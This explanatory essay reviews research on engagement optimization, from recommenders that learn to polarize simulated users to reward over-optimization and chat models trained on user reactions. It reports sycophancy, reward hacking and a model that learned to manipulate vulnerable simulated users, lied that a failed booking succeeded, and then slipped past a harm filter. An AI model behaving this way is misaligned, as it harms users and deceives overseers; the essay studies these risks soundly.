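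Shirali applies the same reasoning to chatbots. A therapy chatbot that affirms everything a person says may prolong conversations while delaying progress, and the person has to turn down pleasant conversations to change the chatbot's behavior. This is probably harder for real users than in the model, because the model assumes that users know what each option is worth to them and that the algorithm already has accurate data on how each type of user behaves.

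### Systems that gain by changing their users

In the models so far, users' preferences are fixed. If recommendations can change those preferences, a system trained to maximize engagement over a long period may get more of it by changing what people like than by serving what they like now.

Suppose a user clicks on 40% of local news stories and 30% of angry political posts, but seeing five political posts raises the second rate to 60%. Over 30 recommendations, local news would get 12 clicks on average, and political posts would get 5 × 0.3 + 25 × 0.6 = 16.5. A system that maximizes the next click would therefore recommend local news, while one that maximizes total clicks would recommend political posts and change the user's behavior, even though nobody told it to.

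In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) tested whether a recommender learns to influence its users' preferences when trained with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. They distinguish between a system that could gain by influencing preferences and one that learns to do so. By their definition, a system exploits this opportunity if its recommendations differ from those it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on preferences.

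Their system made 30 political recommendations to each of five invented users, who ranged from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. The researchers programmed partisan users to become more likely to click on their own side's content each time they saw something from the other side. With left-wing users, the system first identified their leanings, then recommended mostly right-wing content. This got few clicks at first, but it polarized the users, and they then clicked more on the left-wing content that followed. The system learned to polarize every user except the centrist.

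The researchers built the polarization into the users, in a form they call greatly simplified. They also chose a basic learning method that is mathematically guaranteed to find the best strategy eventually. The larger systems that companies use have no such guarantee and might settle on a harmless strategy instead.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared a short-sighted recommender with one trained by reinforcement learning over a longer horizon. For each item that simulated users chose, they computed three scores, based on the users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. They also trained a recommender to maximize the sum of the three scores, which penalizes unusual changes in preferences.

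| Preferences used to judge the items | Short-sighted | Long horizon | Long horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| After random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system got the most engagement, but its users ended up choosing items they would once have found worthless. The short-sighted system also shifted preferences, though less. The penalty prevented most of this, but the penalized system got 30% less engagement than the long-horizon system. The penalized system unsurprisingly scored well on the other two measures, since the researchers had trained it on them. A real platform shouldn't try to keep people's tastes from changing, because people often benefit from new interests.

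Neither study involved real people. Carroll and colleagues chose a setup in which the system would act on its incentive to change preferences, and they say that nobody has yet measured how much harmful influence of this kind occurs in practice. The simulations are good evidence that long-horizon training can reward a system for changing its users, but very little evidence about whether this happens in any deployed feed. Researchers have also looked for this incentive in chat models.

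### When users can leave

Several models also let users quit. In *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (2022), a user who doesn't click on a recommendation may leave for good. In *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* (2025), a single disliked recommendation ends the session. A platform that plans ahead in these models has good reason to please its users. But the models measure users' benefit by their clicks or likes, so they assume that the platform's interests match the users'. In *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022), these interests differ somewhat. Users return more often if what they consumed was valuable enough and less often otherwise, and their interest declines if they consume too much at once, so a platform may gain by suggesting that they take a break.

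The two types of videos from the start of this section show how much protection leaving provides. Suppose each visit consists entirely of X or entirely of Y, and the user can't tell which it will be. If a share f of visits are X, the average visit is worth

1.6 × (1 − f) − 1 × f = 1.6 − 2.6f

A user who thinks clearly about whether to return will quit once f passes about 62%. The threat of quitting therefore limits the harm, but the platform can still take nearly all of the benefit. Similarly, producers in Immorlica and colleagues' model of clickbait add gaming until the user is about to refuse. Competition protects the user more. If a rival app offers a net value of 1 per visit, the user will switch once f passes 23%.

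Differences between users can also give the platform an early warning, because those with better things to do leave before the others. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore recommend tracking the number of users as well as session length.

All of this requires the reflective self to decide whether to return, and to decide well. In the two-selves example, a moreishness of 0.9 makes a session worth −5. A user who thinks moreishness is only 0.5 expects a session to be worth 3 and keeps coming back, at least until they learn from experience. Some visits also happen without that decision. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a video embedded in another site, which can draw people in before they have chosen to visit the platform.

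Habit is the most serious problem, and their model leaves it out. They cite work by Allcott and colleagues suggesting that habit may play a major role in overuse. Suppose that after months of use, skipping a visit feels as bad as losing 0.5. The user will then keep returning until a visit is worth less than −0.5, which lets the platform raise the share of X to about 81%. The user would then have been better off never starting, even though each return visit still feels better than staying away.

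Training for retention can therefore reward a platform for forming habits and for changing preferences. After an app has helped change people's tastes, they may think carefully about whether it is worth their time and decide, based on their new tastes, that it is.

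## Selecting content and generating it under the same approval signal

Advertisers on Facebook can submit several versions of an ad's text, and Meta tests which one people respond to best. Meta has also used the results of these tests to train a model that writes ads. According to *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the company took pairs of ads that were identical except for the body text, with at least 2,000 showings each, and trained a reward model on their click-through rates. The same clicks that once chose between human-written texts now shape new ones. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) states the goal of such a system as a formula:

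average of (click-through rate of the generated text − click-through rate of the human-written text)

A generated text can score higher than the human one by being clearer or by being more misleading, and the formula rewards both equally. A system that only picks among existing texts has the same problem, which may or may not get worse when the system writes the text itself.

Several works support parts of the argument that generating content for approval differs from selecting it for approval. *When Large Language Models Meet Personalization* (2023) distinguishes traditional recommenders, which suggest existing items, from language models, which can create them. *Recommendation with Generative Models* (2024) warns that generative systems can tailor persuasive narratives to individual users. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens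 when developers optimize too strongly for a reward model's score. The remaining steps are inferences from how the two kinds of system work: a generated answer has no independent author and appears without competing answers beside it, and training a model to please people on one subject may change its answers on others.

### How far selection can go

The simplest way to optimize a language model's answers is best-of-N sampling. The system draws N answers to a question, scores them with a reward model and shows the highest-scoring one. This changes which answers people see without changing the model.

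Researchers usually measure the size of such a change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If Q(x) is the probability of answer x before the change and P(x) is its probability afterward, then

KL = Σ P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x))

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If a filter removes the worse half of all answers, the probability of each remaining answer doubles, so the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

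For best-of-N, rank all possible answers from worst to best and let u be an answer's position on that scale, from 0 to 1. One random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere. The best of N falls at u with density N × uᴺ⁻¹, and the average of log u is then −1/N. The divergence is therefore

KL = log N + (N − 1) × (−1/N) = log N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 1,000 this is about 5.9 nats, and for a million it is 12.8. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula gives an upper limit that is not always reached. Earlier papers had claimed it was exact. If a model can give only two answers, each half the time, best-of-N can move it by at most 0.69 nats, however many samples it draws. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extended the limit to a wider class of models, which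 can include image generators.

Best-of-N also can make any single answer at most N times more likely. If a model gives a certain manipulative answer once in a billion responses, choosing the best of 1,000 will show it at most once in a million. Training can make the same answer appear every time, unless the developers impose a limit.

But selection from a large collection isn't very restricted either. If a video site chooses the best of a billion videos, the same formula allows 19.7 nats.

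### Splitting approval into value and error

The divergence doesn't show whether a change is good for users. We can examine this with the earlier example of Goodhart's law, replacing quality with value (how much an answer helps) and the headline's pull with error (everything else that makes people approve of the answer). Approval is the sum of value and error. If each has a standard deviation of 1, approval has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

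The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best answer gains 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6 points of approval. Gao and colleagues give the formula for dividing this gain:

expected value = approval × variance of value / (variance of value + variance of error)

With equal spreads, the gain again splits evenly. The table shows other cases.

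| Spread of the error | Answers to choose from | Gain in value | Gain in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 9.2 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 1.5 | 13.8 |

Multiplying the number of answers by a thousand increases each gain by only about half. A wider spread of errors does much more damage. When that spread triples, error makes up nine tenths of the apparent improvement.

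In this model, training that moves the system by K nats can raise approval by at most 1.41 × √(2K). At 5.9 nats, that limit is about 2.4 in value and 2.4 in error, barely more than selection achieves. At 50 nats, it is about 7.1 in each, and matching it by selection would require drawing more than 10²² answers.

So training can go much further, but in this case the answers also keep getting better. People overrate them by a growing amount, though, which matters if they act on bad advice because it seemed excellent. Optimization would make the answers worse only if the errors were less well behaved.

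### Rare answers with enormous errors

An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an error falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the size of the error grows. When a score has such errors, the highest-scoring of many answers is likely to have an extreme error and ordinary value.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that such errors can make a limit on KL divergence ineffective. Suppose one answer in a million gets 1,000 points of approval purely through error. If a developer trains the model to give such answers 1% of the time, average approval rises by 10 points, more than twice the gain from the best of 1,000 above. But the divergence is only about 0.08 nats, because the other 99% of answers are the same as before.

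More extreme errors require even less divergence. If one answer in a billion gets 100,000 points, giving it once in 10,000 times also adds 10 points on average, with a divergence of about 0.001 nats. Kwa and colleagues show that with heavy-tailed errors, some models reach any level of approval with almost no divergence and no added value. They prove only that such models exist, and training might not find them.

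Kwa and colleagues proved, however, that when errors are light-tailed and independent of value, weakening the penalty on divergence lets value rise without limit. They also tested two open reward models, one of them on 16,000 answers generated by a chat model, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve. An automated search for text with extreme scores found nothing worth exploiting. Using its best result 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only about 0.02 points while adding more than 13 nats of divergence.

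These reward models were trained on people's judgments, and behavioral measures may have longer tails. The predicted chance of a thumbs-up can't exceed 100%, so its error can't be enormous. Conversation length has no such limit, so a few people who talk to a chatbot for ten hours a day could dominate the average. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the problem. On this reasoning, a developer who trains on time spent takes a larger risk than one who trains on predicted thumbs-ups.

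Even light-tailed errors can undo the gains from optimization if their size depends on an answer's true value. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, people judge very good and very bad answers perfectly but overrate average ones as often as they underrate them. The answers with extremely high approval are then almost all average answers that people overrated, so stronger optimization brings value back to where it started. This happens whether the system selects the answers or writes them.

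### Over-optimization curves

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI looked for this kind of decline in 2022. Human judgments were too expensive to collect in the quantities they needed, so they used a large reward model as the "gold" judge. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons of pairs of answers, then optimized a language model against the smaller ones. They could then check every answer with the gold judge.

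The score from the smaller model kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-N: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and larger reward models were less prone to over-optimization. The best-of-N formula, chosen based on results for up to 1,000 samples, correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

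Suppose, for illustration, that α is 1 and β is 0.2. The best-of-N score peaks at 1.25 when the divergence is 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples. It falls back to zero at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion samples per question. Someone using selection will usually run out of money for sampling before the score falls that far.

That supports the argument about danger, but another finding counts against it. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-N to achieve the same effect, so more divergence doesn't necessarily mean more over-optimization. Reinforcement learning also reached a higher peak gold score, so training gave better answers than selection if the developer stopped at the right time.

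*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) later found similar limits in direct preference optimization and related methods. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for true quality. The researchers also tried correcting for length, because long answers often win comparisons, but this did not prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse.

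Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how the amount of preference data affects the limit. In their model, the gain in true value is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true value, K is the divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of answers in the data that are relevant to a given question. Suppose σ is 1 and p is 1%. With a million comparisons, the logarithm is 9.9, so the largest possible gain is about 4.5, and increasing K beyond 9.9 nats can't raise this limit. With a billion comparisons, the limit is 5.8.

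Aouad and colleagues tested this with a much larger gold judge than the one used in 2022, using up to 300,000 comparisons and selecting the best of up to 8,192 answers. The highest gold score grew roughly with the square root of log M, as predicted, although a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest reward model. Best-of-N and an idealized form of reinforcement learning gave similar results. They left tests with human judgments and actual policy training to future work.

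User reactions can supply billions of comparisons, which would raise this limit a little. But the formula assumes that the comparisons reflect true value apart from random noise. If people reliably prefer flattery, more reactions will only teach the model that preference more precisely. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation, since a gold judge can't measure how far people's judgments differ from what they really want.

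### Writing for an audience of one

Someone who wants to open a restaurant can find plenty of videos that praise entrepreneurs in general, but none about why their particular plan is brilliant. A chat model can write that praise in seconds, using details the person has just provided.

A feed can also personalize, but only by selecting from content that someone has already made. Producers need an audience large enough to justify the work, so they rarely tailor content to one person's vanity or loneliness. In training experiments with simulated users, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) found that a model could learn to manipulate the 2% of users who were vulnerable while treating everyone else appropriately.

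In the earlier model, writing for one person increases the spread of the error. It also increases the spread of the value, because a tutor who sees a student's actual mistake can help more than a textbook can. If both spreads triple, both gains triple and the balance stays the same. Personalization is therefore more dangerous only if it increases the ability to flatter more than the ability to help. That is plausible when the user can't check the answer, such as whether a business plan is good, and less so for code, which the user can test by running it.

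A page of search results also protects readers in a way that a single answer doesn't, because the results come from different authors, who have their own reputations and may contradict each other. A reader who doubts the first result can open the second. In a chat, the alternative is usually another answer from the same model, which probably has the same faults. The developer also loses comparative feedback. Clicks on search results were most useful for comparing results that users saw together, while a thumbs-up rates one answer on its own.

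Finally, promoting a flattering video in a feed doesn't change the other videos, but training adjusts parameters that the model uses for all its answers. Rewarding praise for people's poems could therefore also make the model more agreeable about their medical theories. This is the least certain step because the mathematics doesn't imply it, and a model might equally learn to flatter only poets.

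### Objections to the argument

Feeds already generate content indirectly, through the producers who supply them. Publishers copied Upworthy's headlines, and political parties adapted to the points Facebook gave for comments. Battelle Media's *Advertising Built Generative AI. It's About to Rebuild It* (2026) goes further, arguing that a feed assembled from each user's past actions is much like generative AI, "just delivered in a different product envelope".

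This objection largely defeats the claim that selection is bounded. The limit of 5.9 nats applies to one choice from a fixed pool. If producers imitate the winners, the next choice starts from a different pool and can add up to another 5.9 nats. A computer can run the same loop without producers or further training. *Generative Explore-Exploit* (2024) describes a system in which a language model writes questions to suggest to users, receives simulated click rates, and uses them to write more questions. The system works better when it also explores new ideas instead of only imitating past successes.

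The remaining difference is in speed and precision. Producers take days or weeks to adapt, and they adapt to whole audiences, while a chat model can change its approach within one conversation. Producers also pay for their own experiments and can lose readers who feel cheated, so they have some reason to stop before the ranking penalizes them.

The second objection is that a writer can produce better answers than any in the pool. A rare question may have only ten relevant pages, and in the model above, choosing the best of ten raises value by just 1.1. A person with an unusual combination of illnesses may find no page that covers it. If the system refused to generate answers, this person would avoid a persuasive error but would also get nothing useful.

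That is a strong argument against concluding that generation is worse overall, but the risk remains, because the same freedom allows larger errors and a person with a rare question has fewer ways to notice them. Whether the benefit outweighs the risk depends on the spread of error relative to value, and therefore on how well the approval signal tracks whether the answer helped.

Users of a chat model can also say what they want, which is much harder with a feed. They can ask for blunt criticism, complain about flattery or explain their long-term goals. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (2024) argues that recommenders built on language models could reduce the harms of engagement ranking. It cites systems that describe users' preferences in plain language and perform about as well as a standard recommendation method. It also acknowledges that users prefer feeds that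 take no effort, and that trusted agents could become powerful tools for manipulation.

Stated goals help most with faults that users notice. A user who finds compliments tiresome can ask the model to stop, but one who believes them has no reason to object and will probably reward them. Flattery therefore remains a risk despite this objection, although training on whether answers met the user's stated goal would give developers a better signal than training on approval alone.

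The last objection is that developers can limit a model's drift, and most do so by adding a penalty for KL divergence during training. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It made the gold score level off sooner but did not improve the score at a given divergence, though the researchers cautioned that this could depend on their settings. Stopping early is useful, but a developer needs some measure besides approval to know when to stop.

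Retraining the reward model on fresh judgments of the language model's newest answers can teach it about tricks that the old data didn't contain. Gao and colleagues estimated that dividing the same training into k rounds adds β × d × log k to the final score, assuming each round behaves like the first. Retraining doesn't correct the part of the loss that comes from ordinary noise.

Developers can also have a second judge grade answers against written principles, such as a rule against insincere praise. Suppose the errors in approval and in the second judge's scores each have a spread of 3 and are unrelated. If the developer averages the two scores, the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers gains 1.4 in value and 6.2 in error, compared with 1.0 and 9.2 using approval alone. The improvement disappears if the second judge also gives high scores to the same flattery. Limits of this kind weaken the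 claim that training has no cap, since a careful developer will impose one, but that cap may be in the wrong place.

The point about the lack of independent authors and visible alternatives holds up best against all four objections, because better answers and tighter limits still don't give the user another source to compare. A chat product could partly fix this by linking to pages that disagree with its answer. Selecting content from a pool doesn't guarantee that users can compare sources either, since a video feed often shows one item at a time.

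### Feeds of generated video

In September 2025 Meta launched Vibes, a feed inside its Meta AI app that shows only AI-generated videos. Users can make a video from scratch or remix one from the feed (Kumari, 2026, *Meta AI's Vibes video feed may soon get separate smartphone app*). By February 2026 Meta was testing a separate app, which would compete more directly with OpenAI's Sora. The test began in Brazil and Mexico, according to Social Media Today's *Meta’s Testing a Standalone AI Video App*.

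As these reports describe it, Vibes is still mostly a selection system. A person decides what to make, a model produces it, and the feed picks what others see. The main change is that videos take far less effort to produce, so there can be many more of them. In the normal model, increasing the supply from 1,000 videos to a million only modestly raises the gains in value and error, from 2.3 to 3.4.

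Remixing could matter more, because if people mostly remix the videos that the feed shows them, each round of copies starts from the last round's winners. This happened with Upworthy's headlines over weeks, but with remixing it would take minutes. The result would depend on what the feed rewards. Meta said that users were increasingly making and sharing videos with friends, but gave no usage figures for Vibes. It reported that people generated three times as much content in the Meta AI app in the last quarter of 2025 as a year earlier. Social Media Today pointed out that the comparison is misleading, because the app had no such feed for most of that year.

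The two kinds of system would fully merge if a company trained the video model on viewers' reactions and let it make videos for each viewer without another person requesting them. Meta already does the first for advertising text, training the generator on clicks. A video feed that did both would detect within seconds when a viewer lost interest, and could make the next video for that viewer alone.

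## Experiments with chat models trained on user reactions

A chatbot usually gives the user one answer, so the developer has to interpret the user's reaction without a second answer for comparison. Search clicks do allow a comparison, because a user who clicks the third result has passed over the first two.

### What replaces a click

Users rarely give the clearest reactions, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 professional developers who used a coding assistant at Google for nine weeks. The developers pressed one of these buttons about 200 times in about 36,000 exchanges (0.6%).

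Nam and colleagues therefore looked at what the developers wrote next. They used a language model to classify the tone of these messages, and it labeled the tone positive or negative in about 8% of exchanges. Its labels matched those of human readers in 75% of the cases checked. Negative messages were about seven times as common as positive ones, perhaps because developers have to write again when a program is broken but not when it works.

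Conversations with a negative tone were also the longest, at about 10 turns, compared with 6 for positive and 4 for neutral ones. A longer conversation has more chances to include an annoyed or grateful message, which may explain why the neutral ones were shortest but doesn't explain why the negative ones were longer than the positive ones. A long conversation with a coding assistant is often a sign of trouble, so a developer who rewarded length would often be rewarding conversations that went badly.

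Developers who wrote more positively in one four-week period were only slightly more likely to use the assistant in the next. The correlation was 0.15, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. The assistant was built into the software they worked in, so some may have kept using it even though it annoyed them.

Some chat products still record clicks, because their answers cite sources. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) analyzed more than 200,000 queries to Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI. One of its tools lists papers with short summaries, and the other writes a report with citations. Users rated fewer than 2% of the results, but they followed a link from at least 15% of the lists. Among people who had already used Asta, clicking a link predicted a later return at least as well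 as pressing thumbs-up.

However, the meaning of a click changed as users gained experience. By their fourth query, users clicked links in the paper lists 24% less often than on their first, probably because they had learned to get what they needed from the summaries. In the report tool, they opened the evidence behind a claim 27% more often by the fourth query. A developer who counted every missing click as a failure would penalize the summaries that worked best.

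Developers can also fill gaps in user feedback with a language model that grades the answers. On Asta, the model's grades matched users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings for 102 of 138 reports. But users gave 100 of the 138 reports a thumbs-up, so a grader that approved every report would have matched almost as often.

### Which corrections carry over

Several methods for correcting click data could also be used in chat. Asta's reports consist of sections that readers open one at a time, and after the second section, readers open each one less often than the one before. A company could estimate how likely users are to read each part of a long answer, much as it estimates how likely they are to look at each search result. It could also use inverse propensity weighting to give more weight to ratings from people who seldom rate, although it would still learn nothing about people who never rate.

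When a developer shows two answers side by side, one may win because of its position. Showing each pair in both orders cancels this effect, just as swapping neighboring search results does. Length also needs correcting because long answers often win comparisons. The developer can check how much a reward model's scores rise with length and adjust the scores accordingly.

The effect of flattery on ratings is harder to correct for than the effect of position on clicks. A search engine can measure the effect of position by moving a page from third place to first without changing the page, but praise is part of the answer. A developer could write a flattering and a plain version of the same advice and compare their ratings. But to correct millions of other ratings, the developer would have to know how flattering each answer was and whether the user deserved the praise.

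Pressing a chat model's "regenerate" button is the closest equivalent to skipping a search result, because the user has rejected the first answer.

### Conversation length and retention at Chai

Chai is an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional heroes. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) tested ways to make these chatbots more engaging. The chatbots ran on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that is very weak by current standards.

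For each message, the chatbot drafted four replies, a reward model scored them, and the user saw the one with the highest score. The researchers trained the reward model on logged conversations and left the chatbot unchanged. They used three definitions of a good reply: the user kept talking, the user didn't ask for a replacement, or both.

They then tested each version and the unfiltered chatbot on separate groups of new users for 30 days. The table shows how each version's results differed from the unfiltered chatbot's.

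| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10 of every 100 new users would normally be active on day 30, a gain of 30.3% would raise that number to 13. Irvine and colleagues give an uncertainty of about 4.5 percentage points for each retention figure, so the difference between the first two rows is probably real.

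Choosing replies that kept people talking produced more than six times the gain in conversation length but only half the gain in retention. A company that chose the version with the longest conversations would have picked the one that was worst at bringing people back. Perhaps a teasing or unclear reply can get one more message from someone, while a user who asks for a replacement has usually received a bad reply.

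Chai also asked users to rate 5% of replies, and 84.3% of the ratings were the maximum of four stars. Because top ratings were so common, the low ratings contained most of the information. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, within the margin of error. One that predicted three stars or more, and so mainly learned to avoid bad replies, lengthened them by 9.8%.

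The paper's abstract claims that conversations became up to 70% longer, but the largest gain in the results is 54.3%, and part of that came from switching to a different chatbot. An extra second of delay also shortened conversations by 3%, so speed affected the results. The paper is unfinished, and some of its numbers are written as the letter X. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that selecting for user reactions can raise retention on a companion app, and that conversation length is a poor proxy for retention. Irvine and colleagues stated that their goal was engagement, and they did not measure whether the longer conversations benefited users.

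### Training on hearts at Meta

Meta went further and retrained the chat model itself. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can press and hold an answer and pick a heart, which the company calls a Love reaction. They do this for about one answer in a thousand. A heart is a deliberate judgment, so it is explicit feedback, like a thumbs-up, although Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) call it an implicit signal in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*.

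The researchers chose hearts partly because of their link to retention. New users who gave hearts to a 10-percentage-point larger share of answers on their first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher. The researchers controlled for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but the analysis was observational, and warm or enthusiastic people may both give more hearts and come back more.

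Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict whether an answer would get a heart reaction, using a million answers, a tenth of which had one. Across ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had already tested, the model's average prediction had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts.

They then trained three versions of Llama 3 70B, a model Meta released in 2024. The training used the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) in all three versions, as scored by reward models trained on annotators' judgments, and varied only the weight on predicted hearts. Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

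| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million answers | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

The goodbyes are a clear case of over-optimization. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average answer to have received a heart in the training data. Training made goodbyes more common, although they were not the reason those conversations had gone well. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot and it replied that it had been nice chatting. The version with the highest weight repeatedly said goodbye to someone who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

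Chai's reward for continued conversation would have penalized these replies. It encourages a model to drag conversations out, whereas the signal that favored these replies encourages it to end them too early.

The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, and the number of heart reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Answer length hardly changed, because Han and colleagues had made sure that the reward model gave it little weight. Even with this correction, the reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes marked down justified refusals.

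By the paper's calculation, the 28% gain in hearts is too large to be due to chance, while the 9.7% gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 19%. Both calculations treat every prompt as independent, but Meta assigned users rather than individual prompts to each version, so a few people who give many hearts could make the results less certain than they look.

The live test counted hearts, and Han and colleagues report no effect on retention. Their earlier retention analysis gives little reason to expect a large one. A 28% gain raises the share of answers with hearts from 0.1% to 0.128%, an increase of 0.028 percentage points, compared with the 10 points used in that analysis. Even if the link it found between hearts and returning were causal, the odds of returning would rise by only about 0.02%.

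Han and colleagues want to try training for retention, engagement and trust, although they warn that retention is much harder to predict because it is long-term. To fix the goodbyes, they suggest rewarding hearts only on answers that already score well for helpfulness. The chatbot could then still say goodbye when a user is leaving, but it would not be rewarded for cutting someone off.

### Flattery that users prefer

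In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because it flattered users. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, the company explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. In A/B tests, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the A/B tests and launched the update. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, its account doesn't establish how much of the flattery came from the ratings reward.

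A controlled experiment can isolate the effect of flattery from the other changes in a model update. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first measured how common flattery was. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts whose writers the community had judged to be at fault. On average, 11 widely used models told the writer they were not at fault in 51% of these cases.

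The researchers then ran two experiments on how such answers affect people. In one, 804 participants read about a quarrel in which most people blamed the user, followed by an AI reply that either took the user's side or didn't. In the other, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or non-sycophantic. The table shows the difference the sycophantic version made, on scales from 1 to 7.

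| Measure | Imagined quarrel | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they (or the user they read about) were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship, for instance by apologizing | −1.45 | −0.49 |

Participants also rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality in both experiments. They trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who trained on ratings or on whether users intended to return would therefore have favored the version that made people less willing to reconcile.

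The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or to consider that person's view. This may be why people became less willing to apologize, though Cheng and colleagues treat it as an exploratory finding.

The first experiment gives clearer evidence of harm because outsiders had judged who was in the wrong. In the second, nobody heard the other side, and some participants may have had nothing to apologize for. Both experiments compare flattery with replies that didn't take the user's side, so part of the gap may exist because those replies made people more willing to apologize than they would have been without advice. Participants reported what they intended to do, and Cheng and colleagues didn't check whether anyone apologized or went back to the chatbot.

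Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published the final version in *Science* under the same title, covering three experiments with 2,405 people. They reported that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, and that a single conversation made people less willing to take responsibility. The experiments tested what people prefer but did not train a model on those preferences.

### Manipulating simulated users

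Researchers can't ethically let a model learn by trial and error which real people will give it a thumbs-up for encouraging their drug use, so some use language models to simulate the users. Williams and Carroll, whose chat model learned to single out the vulnerable 2% of its simulated users, set up four kinds of conversation: therapy, travel bookings, advice about risky choices, and politics. They started with a safety-trained, 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The simulated users gave each answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained the model on those reactions, then repeated the process with the new model.

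The researchers trained the models with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only single answers marked as good or bad. This suits a chat product, where people seldom compare two answers to the same question.

In the booking conversations, the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the assistant poorly when it admitted the error, and after training it claimed that the booking had gone through. The researchers then had a second language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped lying about bookings but began to talk users out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Publishers could similarly get around Facebook's clickbait classifiers.

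Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little to stop the harmful behavior in the therapy conversations, even when they made up three quarters of the data. The added examples improved the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no worse on those tests than the original, so a developer who relied on them would have found nothing wrong. A test for the harmful behavior would need to include conversations with the kind of user the model had learned to exploit.

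Harmful behavior often carried over from one kind of conversation to another. This is some evidence that rewarding flattery on one subject can lead to flattery on other subjects, although the model was small and heavily trained.

Williams and Carroll wrote the instructions that made the simulated users reward bad advice, so the experiment doesn't show how many real people would do the same. They call the setup for risky choices unrealistic because users who took the harmful step had a good experience and rated the assistant highly. They also tried training the model to plan over as many as ten steps, which might lead to subtler manipulation, but the training was too unstable to increase the harm. The main results held for Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

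### Competing for buyers, voters and readers

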